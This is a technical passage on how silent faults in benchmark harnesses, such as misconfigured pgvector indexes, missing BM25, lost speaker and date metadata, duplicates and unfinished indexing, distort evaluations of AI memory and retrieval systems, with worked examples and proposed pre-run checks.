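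The same study measured how much keyword search contributes. The table gives scores out of 10 on its benchmark of 252 papers about Transformers (the neural network design behind language models), with about 50,000 characters of retrieved text per question. Simple RAG is a baseline that stores overlapping chunks of 1,000 characters.

| System | Embeddings only | With BM25 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
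| Simple RAG | 8.72 | 9.22 | +0.50 |
| Mem0 | 8.95 | 9.24 | +0.29 |
| Theoria | 8.96 | 9.21 | +0.25 |

With keyword search on, the three systems are practically tied. If keyword search had failed only for Simple RAG, that system would have trailed Mem0 by 0.52 points instead of 0.02. A reader would probably have attributed the difference to Mem0's fact extraction.

How much a missing BM25 index lowers scores depends on the material. On the study's other benchmark, 81 papers about AI memory, adding BM25 changed scores by −0.26 to +0.38 points at fixed retrieval budgets, so its absence would have been hard to notice. Sheverev and colleagues think the Transformer papers benefit more because they are full of distinctive names. Embeddings tend to confuse similar methods, while BM25 matches the exact name. One question required a comparison of several papers, including one on the Kimi Linear model.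 Simple RAG scored 5 with embeddings alone, because it never retrieved the key claim about Kimi Linear, and 10 with BM25 added.

### How approximate search misses stored items

A vector index saves time by comparing the question with only some of the stored items, so it can miss an item that an exact search would find. pgvector has two kinds of index for this approximate search, IVFFlat and HNSW.

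When someone creates an IVFFlat index, pgvector uses k-means clustering to divide the vectors already in the table into a chosen number of lists. Each list has a central point, and each vector goes into the list with the nearest center. A search compares the question's vector with the centers and ranks only the vectors in the closest lists. The `probes` setting determines how many lists it searches, and the default is 1. If Melanie's remark about the charity race is close to the question but falls in a list that isn't searched, the search will miss it.

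Suppose an adapter loads 300 rows and creates an index with 100 lists, the number in pgvector's own example command. The average number of candidates per search is

rows × probes / lists = 300 × 1 / 100 = 3

The harness gets about three results whether it requests 10 or 50. Since k-means produces lists of unequal size, the search may return eight rows for one question and only one for the next. Even if all three results are in the true top ten, the search has found only 30% of them.

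pgvector suggests starting with one list per 1,000 rows (for tables of up to a million rows) and setting `probes` to about the square root of the number of lists. For 300 rows, that comes to less than one list, so the table doesn't need this index at all. With 100,000 rows, the same 100 lists would supply about 1,000 candidates per search. A configuration that works well in a large product can therefore fail on a small benchmark.

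An IVFFlat index takes its cluster centers from the rows present at its creation, and Alibaba Cloud recommends rebuilding it after adding data (*approximate index*). This makes it a poor fit for an agent whose memory grows during the test.

HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world) has no such training step and can start from an empty table. It is a graph that links each vector to some of its near neighbours, arranged in layers. The top layer has few vectors and long links, and each layer below has more vectors and shorter links. A search starts at the top and keeps moving to a neighbour that is closer to the question. When no neighbour is closer, it drops down a layer and continues. Along the way it keeps a list of the best candidates, and `ef_search` sets the length of that list. In one of Patlan's tests, raising this setting from 10 to 800 made the results more accurate, but the search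 took nine times as long.

pgvector's default for `ef_search` is 40, so a harness that asks for 100 results gets at most 40. Filters reduce the number further, because pgvector applies them after it has searched the index. Imagine that an adapter puts all ten LoCoMo conversations in one table and restricts each question to its own conversation. If about 10% of the rows pass the filter, only about four of the 40 candidates remain, although the harness asked for ten. In practice more may survive, since a question that names Melanie will tend to match Melanie's conversation. A competing system with a separate table for each conversation would not have the problem.

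Percona's harness had the same problem on a much larger scale. In one run with a filter, 81 of 200 queries returned fewer than ten rows, even though about 99,000 rows met the condition. Since version 0.8.0, pgvector has had an option called iterative scanning, which can continue the search until it has enough results, but it is off by default. For a small benchmark, an ordinary index on the conversation column is simpler and lets PostgreSQL search a single conversation exactly.

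Neither index type includes rows whose vector is missing or, under cosine distance, zero. If a failed request left a zero vector in a row, searches that use a cosine index can't return that row's text.

### An IVFFlat index that returned almost nothing

Odmark, Rubin and van der Vyver (2026) report a real case in *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations*. They tested whether an AI agent repairs computer systems better when it can consult reports on past incidents. Their harness deliberately breaks something in a Kubernetes cluster (a group of machines that run software in containers), lets the agent diagnose and fix it, and scores the attempt between 0 and 1. Before the agent starts, the harness retrieves the most similar past reports and adds them to the prompt.

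The reports were stored in PostgreSQL with an IVFFlat index. While the collection was small, some searches returned between zero and three reports when dozens should have matched. The index was working as documented, so it raised no exception. Rebuilding it changed which reports the same query returned, because the index groups the data using k-means, which starts from random points and can produce different groups each time.

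For each run, the harness recorded whether the agent's actions covered those in a retrieved report. Odmark and colleagues noticed the problem because this measure varied between runs that were supposed to be identical, and some runs retrieved nothing for incidents known to have matching reports. They replaced the index with HNSW at pgvector's default build settings (16 links per vector), and repeated queries then gave consistent results. The collection was so small that exact search would probably have been fast enough too.

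The paper says the faulty index would have made retrieval look less useful than it is, by an unknown amount, and it doesn't report scores from before and after the change. In a later controlled test, retrieval raised the average score by 0.039 across three types of incident, which was not statistically significant. With an effect that small, nobody could have spotted the broken index from the final scores.

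### Stores that are empty, frozen or too large

Sheverev and colleagues describe two further incidents, both with the vector database Qdrant. In the first, a symbolic link (a file that points to another location) should have led to a folder of stored embeddings, but after a change of working directory it led to an empty folder. The memory then returned zero characters for most questions, again without raising an exception. On that benchmark, the memory and retrieval systems scored between 5.65 and 8.04 out of 10 at their normal settings, compared with 2.64 without retrieval. If nobody had found the broken link, it could easily have lowered the affected system's score by several points.

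The second incident happened because the store was too large. Qdrant has a local mode that runs inside the test program, and Qdrant warns against using it for more than 20,000 points (a point is an embedding plus its text and other fields). The team's store had reached 38,330 points when the program ran out of memory. The team noticed the problem only when a later query crashed while loading the data. A trial run with a handful of papers would have passed. A system that splits every paper into short facts also reaches the limit sooner than one that stores long chunks.

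A run can run out of memory without visibly crashing. On one of Percona's runs, the operating system killed the process doing the work. The main program never checked how that process had ended, so it exited successfully after three hours without writing any results. Patlan notes that this looked just like a run with nothing left to do.

The write path in IBM's assistant CUGA was broken, so its store never grew. Such a store can still contain items the developers put there at the start, so a test that only checks whether a search returns something could pass. Jayaram and colleagues recommend checking that the number of stored items increases during a run.

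### Questions asked before indexing has finished

Even a correct index is incomplete for a while in some memory systems, which accept a conversation, return immediately, and do the extraction and indexing in the background. Sheverev and colleagues describe Graphiti's indexing as asynchronous. Neo4j also creates new indices in the background, according to *Indexes for search performance*, a copy of its manual. A harness that sends questions as soon as the last write call returns may be testing a memory that contains only part of the conversation.

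The latest sessions are usually the ones missing, because harnesses tend to load sessions in date order. Suppose a user mentions her dentist in March and says in June that she has switched to a new one. If the June session isn't searchable yet, the system returns the March remark and gives the old dentist's name. The system then appears to handle updated facts badly. A competitor that finishes indexing before it returns from each write would answer correctly. The size of the error also depends on how busy the machine is, so a rerun may give a different score.

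Waiting for a fixed time is risky for the same reason, so it is better to check the index's status in the database. Neo4j's *Create and Query Full-Text Index*, a lesson in the company's online course, says an index is ready to query once its state is "ONLINE". The listing that gives the state also shows what percentage of the index is filled. PostgreSQL similarly reports the progress of indices under construction, but neither database shows whether the memory system still has conversations waiting in its own queue.

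A status message can also be misleading. In *Full-Text is created and online but is not working*, a Neo4j user describes an index that was listed as online but returned nothing for a code search. The user had created it with a nondefault analyzer, the component that splits text into searchable terms, and reports that the index worked without that option. In Percona's tests, the status of one database server showed that it was accepting connections before it had created the database it was supposed to create.

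The harness should therefore also search for an item from the last session it loaded, and begin the test only once the search returns it. If the system indexes sessions in parallel, the last one may finish before the others, so the harness should also compare the number of stored items with the ingestion log.

### Duplicates and unequal collections

A store can also contain duplicate data, for example when a run crashes halfway and the operator restarts it without clearing the store. MyForgeLabs' *Benchmark data-pipeline fidelity gotchas*, a set of engineering notes, describes a store that first received 89 sessions and then 573 documents that included the same 89 sessions, so each of those sessions had two IDs. Removing the duplicates lowered measured recall by 6 to 10 points.

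Duplicates can raise a score through the way hybrid retrieval merges its results. A common method is reciprocal rank fusion, which gives a document 1/(60 + rank) points for its place in each list of results and adds up the points. Consider a document that ranks first in both the embedding list and the keyword list:

2 × 1/61 = 0.033

Now take a less relevant document with two copies, in fifth and sixth place in both lists. If the code adds up the points of both copies, the document gets

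2 × (1/65 + 1/66) = 0.061

and moves ahead of the better match. This raises the score if the test questions happen to be about the duplicated documents, as they may well have been here. Otherwise it pushes the right documents down.

The same duplicates can also lower a score. If the scoring code only has the IDs from the second load, a search that finds the first copy counts as a miss. And if the system returns copies as separate results, ten results may include only five different items. MyForgeLabs doesn't name the people behind the notes or publish the data, so the figure of 6 to 10 points is only a rough indication.

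Some duplicates come from the memory system rather than the harness. In IBM's memory library, an agent might learn the same lesson about reading results page by page from five different tasks, and copies of that lesson would fill the top search results. Jayaram and colleagues merge such lessons for this reason. If a memory system creates near-duplicates from data that the harness loaded once, the lower score is a fair measure of the system.

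The systems under comparison may also hold different amounts of data. In the same engineering notes, one system has 89 documents and another has 573. Picking five documents at random would find the right one 5.6% of the time in the first and 0.9% in the second. The notes' conclusion that the smaller collection is about six times easier applies only to guessing. A working search is much less sensitive to the size of the collection. Sheverev and colleagues asked the same 48 questions with 80 papers in memory and again with 252. Theoria's score rose from 8.45 to 8.71, Mem0's fell from 8.72 to 8.52 and Simple RAG's fell from 8.17 to 8.08. All three changes are smaller than the 0.3 points that the team regards as noise.

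Leaving out documents that the questions need is more serious. In the same study, Hindsight's server refused files above roughly 300 kilobytes, which excluded the three largest papers, so Hindsight could not retrieve evidence from them, while its competitors could. The team treats this as a property of the product, since a developer using the default settings would face the same limit. That seems fair as long as the team reports the missing papers. If an adapter had dropped them by mistake, the lower score would not be evidence about Hindsight.

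The expected results also have to match the rows that were loaded. Patlan reports that Percona's harness sometimes loaded only a subset of the rows but scored the searches against the nearest neighbours in the full dataset. Many of those neighbours had never been loaded, so every database appeared to perform badly.

### Comparing an index with an exact search

To find out how much an approximate index misses, an operator can run the same searches with and without it. The share of the exact results that the index also returns is its index recall:

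index recall = (items in both result lists) / (items in the exact list)

This differs from the retrieval recall that benchmarks report, which counts labelled evidence. Index recall needs no labels, because the exact search supplies the right answer. In PostgreSQL, one setting turns index scans off for a single transaction:

```sql
-- normal search
SELECT id FROM memories
WHERE conversation = 7
ORDER BY embedding <=> :question LIMIT 10;

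-- exact search
BEGIN;
SET LOCAL enable_indexscan = off;
SELECT id FROM memories
WHERE conversation = 7
ORDER BY embedding <=> :question LIMIT 10;
COMMIT;
```

About a hundred real benchmark questions should be enough to reveal a serious problem. The harness should embed each question once and use that embedding for both the normal search and the exact search, because embedding it again could produce slightly different numbers. It should also run EXPLAIN on the normal search to check that PostgreSQL is using the vector index. If it isn't, both searches are exact and recall will be 100% even if the index is bad.

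Both searches need the same filter. Percona's harness at first compared filtered results with the nearest neighbours in the whole table, which gave every database a recall close to zero. Duplicates can cause a smaller error. Two copies of a text are equally close to the question, so the searches may return different copies, and comparing IDs would count a false miss. Comparing distances instead avoids this.

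The harness should record the number of results as well as the recall. If there are ten correct items, a search that returns only six of them has 60% recall, and so does a search that returns ten items of which four are wrong. Patlan points out that these cases need different repairs. The first needs iterative scanning, and the second needs a wider search, which in pgvector means a higher `ef_search` or more `probes`. On a conversation benchmark with a few thousand rows, removing the vector index may be the easiest way to fix both.

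Index recall compares the index's results with those of an exact search over the same stored data, so it doesn't reveal errors in the data itself. If the harness loaded only half the conversation, or stored each remark without the speaker's name, the two searches could still agree perfectly.

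## Speakers, dates and sources lost on the way into memory

Attribution metadata records who said something, when, and which conversation or document it came from. If the harness loses the speaker's name and the date, the memory system can still find the right remark, but the answering model has no record of who said it or when.

Suppose two friends, Nora and Iris, exchange four messages:

| Speaker | Date | Text |
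|---|---|---|
| Nora | 4 March 2023 | I adopted a dog from the shelter this morning! |
| Iris | 4 March 2023 | Lovely! I'm still trying to talk my landlord into one. |
| Nora | 10 June 2023 | I moved to Leeds yesterday and I'm surrounded by boxes. |
| Iris | 10 June 2023 | I hope it's quieter than your old street. |

The test asks "Who adopted the dog?" and then, about the same person, "When did she move?" The correct answers are Nora and 9 June 2023. Now suppose that the adapter passes on only the text field:

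```python
for turn in session["turns"]:
    memory.add(turn["text"])
```

The memory now holds four messages without a speaker's name or a date. For the first question, the search will probably return the message about the shelter, so retrieval recall is 100%. But the answering model sees only that "I" adopted a dog, and has to guess or decline. For the second question, it can answer "yesterday" at best. High recall with low accuracy makes the answering model look weak, although the error occurred when the data was loaded.

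### How the fields disappear

A harness that tests several systems usually converts every benchmark into a common message format. If that format has no speaker field, the speakers' names are lost before any adapter runs. In *SpeakerMem-R1*, Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2026) represent each message by its text, speaker, time and channel. When they compared their system with others, they kept speaker and source metadata "where supported". This is reasonable, but a system whose interface has no speaker field may have received less information than its competitors. On *GroupMemBench* (2026), a benchmark of group conversations, Mem0 scored 21.6% in this comparison and plain BM25 search scored 44.6%. The scores alone don't show whether missing fields contributed to that gap.

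An adapter can also leave out a feature the product supports. Goel and colleagues disclose that Mem0 can delete records by ID but that their adapter doesn't expose this function.

Chat interfaces usually label each message "user" or "assistant", but LoCoMo's conversations are between two people. If the adapter labels both of them "user", a system that builds a profile of the user will merge Nora and Iris into one person who has a dog and is also asking her landlord for permission to get one. Zep's developers say Mem0 made this mistake when it tested Zep. If the adapter labels Iris "assistant" instead, a system that extracts facts only from the user's messages will ignore everything she says.

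Dates are easy to miss because LoCoMo's data file gives one date for each session, separate from the turns. If the adapter doesn't pass it on, many systems use the current time instead. A harness that loads the conversation on 5 December 2026 would then date Nora's move to 4 December 2026. The answering prompt can make this error worse. The LoCoMo prompt in *Query-focused and Memory-aware Reranker for Long Context Processing* (2026) instructs the model to work out dates from each memory's timestamp. In its example, a memory from May 2022 mentions a trip to India "last year", so the trip took place in 2021. With an ingestion date in 2026, a model that followed the instruction correctly would answer 2025. The Mem0 prompt that *ContextFact* (2026) reuses has the same rule. It also instructs the model to trust the most recent memory when two conflict. With ingestion times, that is the one the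 harness loaded last.

Other programs replace a missing date with a placeholder, often 1 January 1970, the start of Unix time. *Adaptive Temporal Retrieval for Time-Sensitive Question Answering* (2026) reports this date on 662 of the 5,931 passages it used from TimeQA, a benchmark about facts that change over time. Another 658 passages were dated to the birth year of the person they described. One of the methods compared filtered passages by date, so more than a fifth of the dates it used were doubtful. The paper acknowledges that this made the method a weak baseline.

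Chunking can separate a remark from its date even when the adapter passes the date on. Suppose the adapter writes "10 June 2023, Nora and Iris" at the top of a 5,000-character session, and the system cuts the session into 512-character chunks that overlap by 100 characters. Only the first of the 12 chunks contains the header. Repeating the speaker and date on every turn fixes this but adds some text.

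*Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (2026) describes this problem in its baseline. The paper's system converts phrases such as "last month" to absolute dates when it stores them, while the session date is still available. The baseline retrieves chunks that may contain the phrase without the date. The new system leads by 6.8 points on LoCoMo's four usual categories, mainly because of questions about time, and the two tie on open-domain questions. Adding the session date to each of the baseline's chunks would show how much of the lead comes from the memory design.

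### Fields lost when records are merged

A later stage can lose fields that the adapter and the chunking code preserved. Jayaram and colleagues found two such faults in IBM's memory library, which merges similar lessons from an agent's past tasks into guidelines. Each guideline has a support count, the number of lessons merged into it.

An early version of the merging code built each guideline's metadata from a fixed list of fields, so any field not on the list disappeared without an error. The lost fields included the support count and a tag another team relied on, which recorded how the guideline had been generated. Code like this loses data whenever someone adds a field without updating the list. It is safer to copy all the fields and then change only those that need it.

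The other fault made support counts too high. A language model chose which lessons to merge and returned their numbers. If it repeated a number, as in "2, 2, 5", the code counted three lessons instead of two. An automated code review tool flagged this before any person noticed it.

These faults matter because the library's retrieval mode uses the metadata. It always gives the agent the guidelines with a support count of at least three, then adds others whose source tasks resemble the current one. The other mode gives the agent every guideline, so a missing count would harm only the retrieval mode in a comparison of the two. With gpt-oss-120b, selecting about 29 guidelines gave a task completion rate of 55.4%, compared with 51.2% for all 199, and a fault in the selection could easily have hidden that difference. Jayaram and colleagues found the faults while turning the library into a product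 and don't report an effect on any benchmark score.

Their remedy is a conservation rule:

sum of support over all guidelines = number of original lessons

Using the language model DeepSeek-V3.2, the library merged 290 lessons into 191 guidelines. Of these, 144 came from a single lesson, so the support counts of the other 47 must add up to 146. The code now reports the total before and after merging and keeps any lesson the model leaves out. A regression test enforces this.

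Two errors can still cancel out. If the code counts lesson 2 twice and loses lesson 5, the total is still 290. A stricter test would store the IDs of the merged lessons and check that each one appears exactly once. Checking the total also doesn't detect the loss of other fields, such as the source task. Jayaram and colleagues therefore recommend more broadly that every stage preserve any field a later stage uses to filter or rank.

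### Why the same omission hurts some systems more

An adapter bug can make two memory systems lose different amounts of information from identical input. Suppose an adapter stores "Nora: I adopted a dog from the shelter this morning!" but leaves the speaker field empty. A system that keeps the raw text loses almost nothing, because keyword search can match "Nora" and the answering model can read the name. A system that files facts under the person they concern may be unable to file this one, or may file it under a default user. If the adapter instead fills in the field but leaves the name out of the text, the raw-text system may be the one that loses the speaker.

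In *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, Deng and Sinchaisri (2026) measured how speaker names affect search results. They generated artificial message histories in which facts such as meeting times changed, then ran 1,200 queries. A result counted as clean if it contained the current value, no outdated value and no value belonging to someone else with the same first name. BM25 gave clean results for 87.3% of queries when participants' names were in both the query and the stored text, and for 77.4% without them. Most of the drop came from missing the current value, which BM25 found every time with names but only 89.1% of the time without them. The share of results with a value from the wrong person hardly changed.

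Embedding search with names was clean for 83.6% of queries, 3.7 points behind BM25 with names. If an adapter had dropped the names only from the BM25 arm, BM25 would have been 6.2 points behind, and the comparison would have wrongly favoured embedding search.

Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct experiment on dates, reported in *Retrieved but Not Delivered*. They used MemLens, a benchmark of long conversations with photographs, and gave an 8-billion-parameter model ten retrieved messages per question. They kept the messages and their order fixed and changed only the dates. On 194 questions about time, correct dates raised accuracy by 8.76 points compared with no dates, while dates shuffled among the messages lowered it by 5.67 points. If ingestion times have an effect similar to that of shuffled dates, an adapter that can't supply the real date should leave the field empty,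 as long as the memory system doesn't fill it in.

Almost all the damage was to questions about time. In a separate run, scores on those questions were 13.92 points higher with correct dates than with shuffled ones, but scores on the other 505 answerable questions barely changed. Over all 789 questions, the gap was 3.17 points. Someone who looked only at the overall score might attribute that gap to a slightly worse memory system.

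The same approach could work for names. *PERSIST* (2026), a paper on memory for spoken dialogue, labels questions by how they refer to speakers. Some name a person and ask for a fact, some give a fact and ask for the person, and others don't depend on the speaker. If a harness reported scores separately for each group, lost names would probably show up as lower scores in the first two.

The effect of a missing date also depends on how the memory system uses time. *LiCoMemory* (2025) reports that removing the system's time weighting lowered its two temporal reasoning scores from 71.4 to 48.9 and from 81.3 to 53.5. In *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026), removing temporal ranking and filtering lowered the score on LongMemEval-S's temporal questions by 6.0 points and the overall score by 2.0. *Temporal Evidence Forests for Long-Horizon Multi-Party Conversational Memory* (2026) reports that removing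 the component that organizes memories by time lowered overall GroupMemBench scores by 4.17 points with one model and 5.23 with another. These experiments switched off code that uses dates and didn't necessarily remove the dates themselves, so they are only a rough guide to the effect of an adapter fault.

Dates also matter in systems that keep one current value for each fact. If the system replaces the old value whenever a new one arrives, it keeps whichever value arrives last, even if that value is older. When Deng and Sinchaisri delivered 30% of their update sequences out of order, the share of clean results fell by 13 percentage points. Ordering the updates by their stated dates restored it. A harness that loads sessions in parallel without passing their dates could cause the same loss. A system that stores every message would keep both values, but it might return the outdated one.

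When several conversations share a store, a conversation ID can distinguish speakers who have the same first name. LoCoMo has several such speakers, including more than one John. When Deng and Sinchaisri put all ten conversations in one store and asked about these speakers, 54.3% of the prompts contained a fact from a namesake's conversation. Filtering by participant name reduced this to 30.1%, but it can't separate one John from another. Some errors about speakers will remain even with a correct adapter, because a few LoCoMo questions name the wrong person.

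### Titles that revealed the answer

Metadata can also raise a score unfairly. MyForgeLabs describes a search benchmark in which the memory software created a title for each document from its opening characters. The test questions came from headings and filenames, which often appeared in those same characters, so the titles gave the search an extra copy of the words in the questions.

Recall on a collection of 89 sessions fell from 92% to 76% when every document was reloaded with the same neutral title. A competing system that did not create titles could have trailed by up to 16 points without being any worse at searching the content.

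Titles aren't always a leak, since real documents have them and people often search for words they remember from them. They were a problem here because the questions and titles came from the same text. Repeating the run with neutral titles, as MyForgeLabs recommends, shows how much of the score depends on the original titles. Every system in the comparison should get the same titles, whether real or neutral.

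### Losses inside the memory system

A memory system can also discard names and dates that the harness supplied correctly. *Voice Agents* (2026) calls it "provenance loss" when summarizing or merging memories obscures a statement's source, time or later correction. If the system loses these details in its normal configuration, the lower score is fair.

*GroupMemBench* found that BM25, which stores messages without any language-model processing, beat four of the five memory systems tested. It argues that those systems did worse because they turn a conversation into self-contained facts, which discards information about who was speaking to whom. A word such as "token" can mean different things to different members of a group, and the stored fact may not show whose meaning applies.

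*Fidelity Before Structure* (An, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison that changed only what the memory stored. On LoCoMo's questions about time, raw chunks of conversation scored 50.2% and records extracted by a language model scored 31.2%. One question asks when Caroline joined a support group. The raw chunks include the dated message, but the extracted records contain the answer only if the extraction step kept the date.

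In the same paper, a simpler retrieval baseline with chunks of the same size scored only 14.0% on questions about time, or 16.5% with a reranker. With the reranker, it beat the raw-chunk pipeline by 41.1% to 35.5% on multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts. Missing dates would produce this pattern, but the pipelines also differed in search method, number of chunks retrieved and prompts.

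In *DynamicMem*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined what was missing from the evidence that memory systems returned. Their benchmark simulates 15 months of a person's activity in 16 apps, and one task is to reconstruct the person's current attributes, habits and preferences. The researchers sampled 300 imperfect answers to this task from each system and had a language model classify what was wrong with the evidence. In four systems that merge, summarize or otherwise restructure the logs, the evidence lacked the "identity" of the answer in 35–36% of these failures. "Identity" here means the central activity, preference or named thing, such as which gym the person uses, not the identity of a speaker.

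Xie and colleagues conclude that structured memory tends to lose the specific thing a fact is about. But this information was also missing in 31% of the failures for plain retrieval over raw chunks, and with 300 failures per system, the standard error of the difference between two systems is nearly four percentage points. The evidence that about a third of failures lacked this information is stronger than the evidence that structured systems lose it more often. These percentages are also shares of failures, so they don't show how often each system lost the information overall.

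### Writing one record and reading it back

A round-trip test can catch many of these faults in a few minutes. It sends one record through the real adapter, searches for it, and compares every field with the original:

```python
record = {
    "text": "I adopted a dog from the shelter this morning!",
    "speaker": "Nora",
    "date": "2023-03-04",
    "source": "conversation-7/session-3/turn-12",
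}

adapter.add(record)
adapter.wait_until_indexed()
found = adapter.search("Who adopted the dog?", k=1)[0]

lost = {field: (value, found.get(field))
        for field, value in record.items()
        if found.get(field) != value}
assert not lost, lost
```

With the text-only adapter, the test fails and prints the three missing fields. The store should start empty so that the search can't return an older copy. The text omits Nora's name so that the test can't pass by finding it there, and the date is years before the run so that an ingestion time stands out.

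The expected values have to come from the original record. Long and colleagues point out that automatically generated tests often record what a program currently does, so they can't distinguish a silent error from correct behavior. If someone saved the adapter's current output as the expected result, the test would pass even though the speaker is missing.

Some differences are harmless. A database may return the date as `2023-03-04T00:00:00Z`, so the test should parse both dates before comparing them and check that a time zone shift hasn't moved the event to 3 March. A system that extracts facts may return "Nora adopted a dog on 4 March 2023" instead of the original message, so the test should check that the name and date appear somewhere in the result. If a field is missing, the adapter's request will show whether the adapter or the memory system lost it.

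One short record won't expose every fault. A message from Iris shows whether the system keeps the two speakers apart, a remark near the end of a long session shows whether chunking cuts off the date, and a pair of near-duplicate messages tests the merging code. The operator should also read the finished prompt for one of these questions, because the code that formats search results can leave out a name or date that the memory system stored and returned correctly.

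## Checks to pass before the full run

Before paying for a full run, an operator can use a small corpus and a few dozen questions to check that the whole corpus loaded, keyword search is on and the judge works. Writing one record and reading it back doesn't show any of this, because it tests only a single path through the adapter.

Sheverev and colleagues recommend such a "doctoring" phase because they noticed their missing package, broken link and oversized store only after the experiments had begun. They propose six checks for every system:

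| Check | Fault it catches | Fault it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A query with a known answer returns some text | An empty or unreachable store | Text that has nothing to do with the query |
| The amount of text returned is close to the planned amount | An adapter that ignores the limit or cuts the text short | The right amount of the wrong text |
| Embedding search and keyword search are both on | A missing package or index that turns one of them off | A search that runs but ranks badly |
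| The number of stored items matches the ingestion log | Writes that failed or happened twice | Items stored without a speaker, a date or a valid embedding |
| The number of source documents matches the corpus list | Documents that the system refused or the adapter skipped | Documents that lost their second half |
| Changing k changes the amount of text returned | A setting that never reaches the system | A limit that works but differs between systems |

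Two of the checks concern the amount of text each system returns, because that alone can decide a comparison. With its normal settings, Graphiti returned whole papers and scored 8.04 out of 10 on the papers about AI memory. When it was limited to the output of its graph, about 30,000 characters, it scored 5.27. An equal limit is also hard to set, because Hindsight ignored the requested number of results, Cognee returned large chunks, and Graphiti applied its limit separately to each type of search.

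A setting that never reaches the system can turn a right answer into a wrong one. One question was why one search method had outperformed another in a paper, and by how much. Simple RAG named the losing method as the better one and scored 0 with 10,000 characters of context, but scored 10 with 30,000.

A few of the six checks need data in the store, and none of them covers the answering model or the judge. A workable order is to check the configuration, load a small corpus, compare counts, run probe queries, test each retrieval mode, and then run a small end-to-end sample.

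### Configuration and dependencies

The harness should import every optional package the system needs and stop if one is missing. It should then send one real request to each remote model, using the same settings as the full run. That request would have exposed both the temperature setting that IBM's model rejected and the nonexistent reranker address in the UCLA-led study.

The harness should read the settings back from the running system, because a configuration file only records what someone asked for. Son and colleagues' switch for turning memory off did nothing because it was in the client program, while the agent ran on a server. They now accept a run as memory-free only if the request to the server turned memory off. If they can't read the record of that request, the run fails the check.

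MemPalace had a harmless fault of this kind. It stores text in ChromaDB, an open-source vector database, and until version 3.3.0 it didn't set ChromaDB's distance measure. According to *Spatial Metaphors for LLM Memory*, the database therefore used Euclidean distance instead of cosine similarity. MemPalace's default embeddings all have length 1, so both measures rank results in the same order. With an embedding model whose vectors differ in length, the rankings could have changed without raising an error.

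A configuration check can't detect bad data, and a service that responds at the start may fail an hour later.

### A small corpus and its counts

The operator next loads a small corpus into an empty store. Leftovers from earlier runs are especially harmful if the system also writes to memory while it answers questions. Son and colleagues' agent stored its reasoning traces under the questions that prompted them, so a rerun could retrieve the agent's earlier conclusions. In one run, all 100 questions already had a stored trace. Clearing the traces between runs lowered the score on one dataset from 0.295 to 0.228. Son and colleagues suggest searching the store with the test questions before a run and treating a close match as contamination.

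The trial corpus should include the longest document, because length limits and parser errors often affect only long inputs. It also needs many more items than the search returns. MemPalace once reported 100% on LoCoMo with k set to 50. No LoCoMo conversation has more than 32 sessions, so every search returned the entire conversation. With k at 10 and no reranking, recall was 60.3%. If a trial corpus has only eight items, every probe will pass at k = 10 even if the embeddings are random. With 200 items, a random ranking would pass only 5% of the time.

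After loading, the harness should compare the corpus list with the documents that the system accepted, and the ingestion log with the items in the store. It should also count the items that have a valid embedding and those in the keyword index. Comparing IDs is safer than comparing totals, because two missing items and two duplicates leave the total unchanged. A system that extracts facts has no correct number of items, but a long document that produced none should be checked.

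During the run, the harness should also confirm that the store grows beyond its starting count, as Jayaram and colleagues recommend.

Some faults appear only at full scale. When the IBM team asked a reasoning model to merge hundreds of lessons in one call, the model reached its output limit and returned truncated JSON. The team now merges the lessons in batches and repeats the process until the result stops changing. A trial with 20 lessons would probably have missed the problem, so an operator should repeat the counts after loading the full corpus and before asking the first scored question.

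### Probe queries

A probe query is a test question whose correct retrieval result the operator knows in advance. For example, "When did Melanie run the charity race?" should return Melanie's remark about the race, along with her name and the session date. The remark should appear only once, and every other result should come from the same conversation.

The number of results should also equal k, both when the memory system returns them and when they reach the prompt. MyForgeLabs describes a harness that fetched five results and dropped two because their IDs didn't match known documents, though those two may have been the right ones.

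The wording of the probes also affects recall. The same notes report 85% recall on queries built from rare words and 70% on queries built from headings, though wording explains only part of that gap because the developers had tuned their system on the first set. Probes that copy rare words from the text are easy for keyword search and may hide a broken embedding search, so some probes should paraphrase the text instead.

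A healthy system will sometimes fail a difficult probe. To avoid false alarms, the operator can first confirm with an exact search that the right item ranks near the top.

If the system stores text word for word, the harness can also generate probes by using stored messages as queries. Each message should come back first, or tied with an identical copy. This check finds missing rows and zero vectors, but it doesn't test an IVFFlat index properly. The query has the same embedding as the stored message, so the search goes to the list that contains it, while a real question may lead to a different list.

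### How many probes to run

Suppose a fault hits a random share f of queries, and a probe always fails when it meets the fault. The chance that n probes all miss it is (1 − f)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of meeting the fault at least once, that figure must be 0.05 or less, which gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

The table applies this formula to faults of different sizes. The middle column shows how much each fault would lower the score of the invented system that gets 75% when it works and 25% without memory.

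| Share of queries hit (f) | Loss of score | Probes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.0 points | 14 |
| 10% | 5.0 points | 29 |
| 5% | 2.5 points | 59 |
| 2% | 1.0 points | 149 |
| 1% | 0.5 points | 299 |

Three or four probes, about what someone would type by hand, are enough to catch only a fault that hits more than half of all queries. But each probe needs only an embedding and a search, with no answering model or judge, so running 149 probes per adapter is practical on most systems. If the fault spoils only half of the probes it touches, the effective f is halved, so at f = 20% the operator would need 29 probes instead of 14.

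Many faults affect some kinds of query more than others. In LongMemEval, 56 of the 500 questions are about things the assistant said. If an adapter dropped every message from the assistant, ten randomly chosen probes would have about a 30% chance of including none of those questions. A single probe chosen from those 56 would expose the fault.

It is therefore better to stratify the probes by choosing some from every group that a fault might affect on its own. If a fault affects half the questions of one type, five probes of that type have a 97% chance of including at least one affected question. For LongMemEval's six types, this requires 30 probes.

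Grouping probes only by question type can miss bugs. Weft's parser failed on every long input, so probes about short messages would have passed however many the developer ran. A good set also covers the longest sessions, text from the end of a session, both speakers and the last data loaded. Rate limits tend to affect many items in a row, so the probes should be spread across the whole loading period.

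### Each retrieval mode on its own

In hybrid retrieval, a working embedding search can hide a broken keyword search, as happened with Mem0's missing package. The operator should run probes with embeddings only, with keywords only and with both.

Suppose the store contains Nora's message "I adopted a dog from the shelter this morning!" The query "Who has a new pet?" shares no important word with it, so only embedding search has a good chance of finding the message. A query for an exact product code or an unusual surname similarly tests keyword search. If the combined results are identical to the embedding results on every probe, keyword search is probably contributing nothing. Comparing results with and without a reranker should likewise show that it changes the order of at least some of them.

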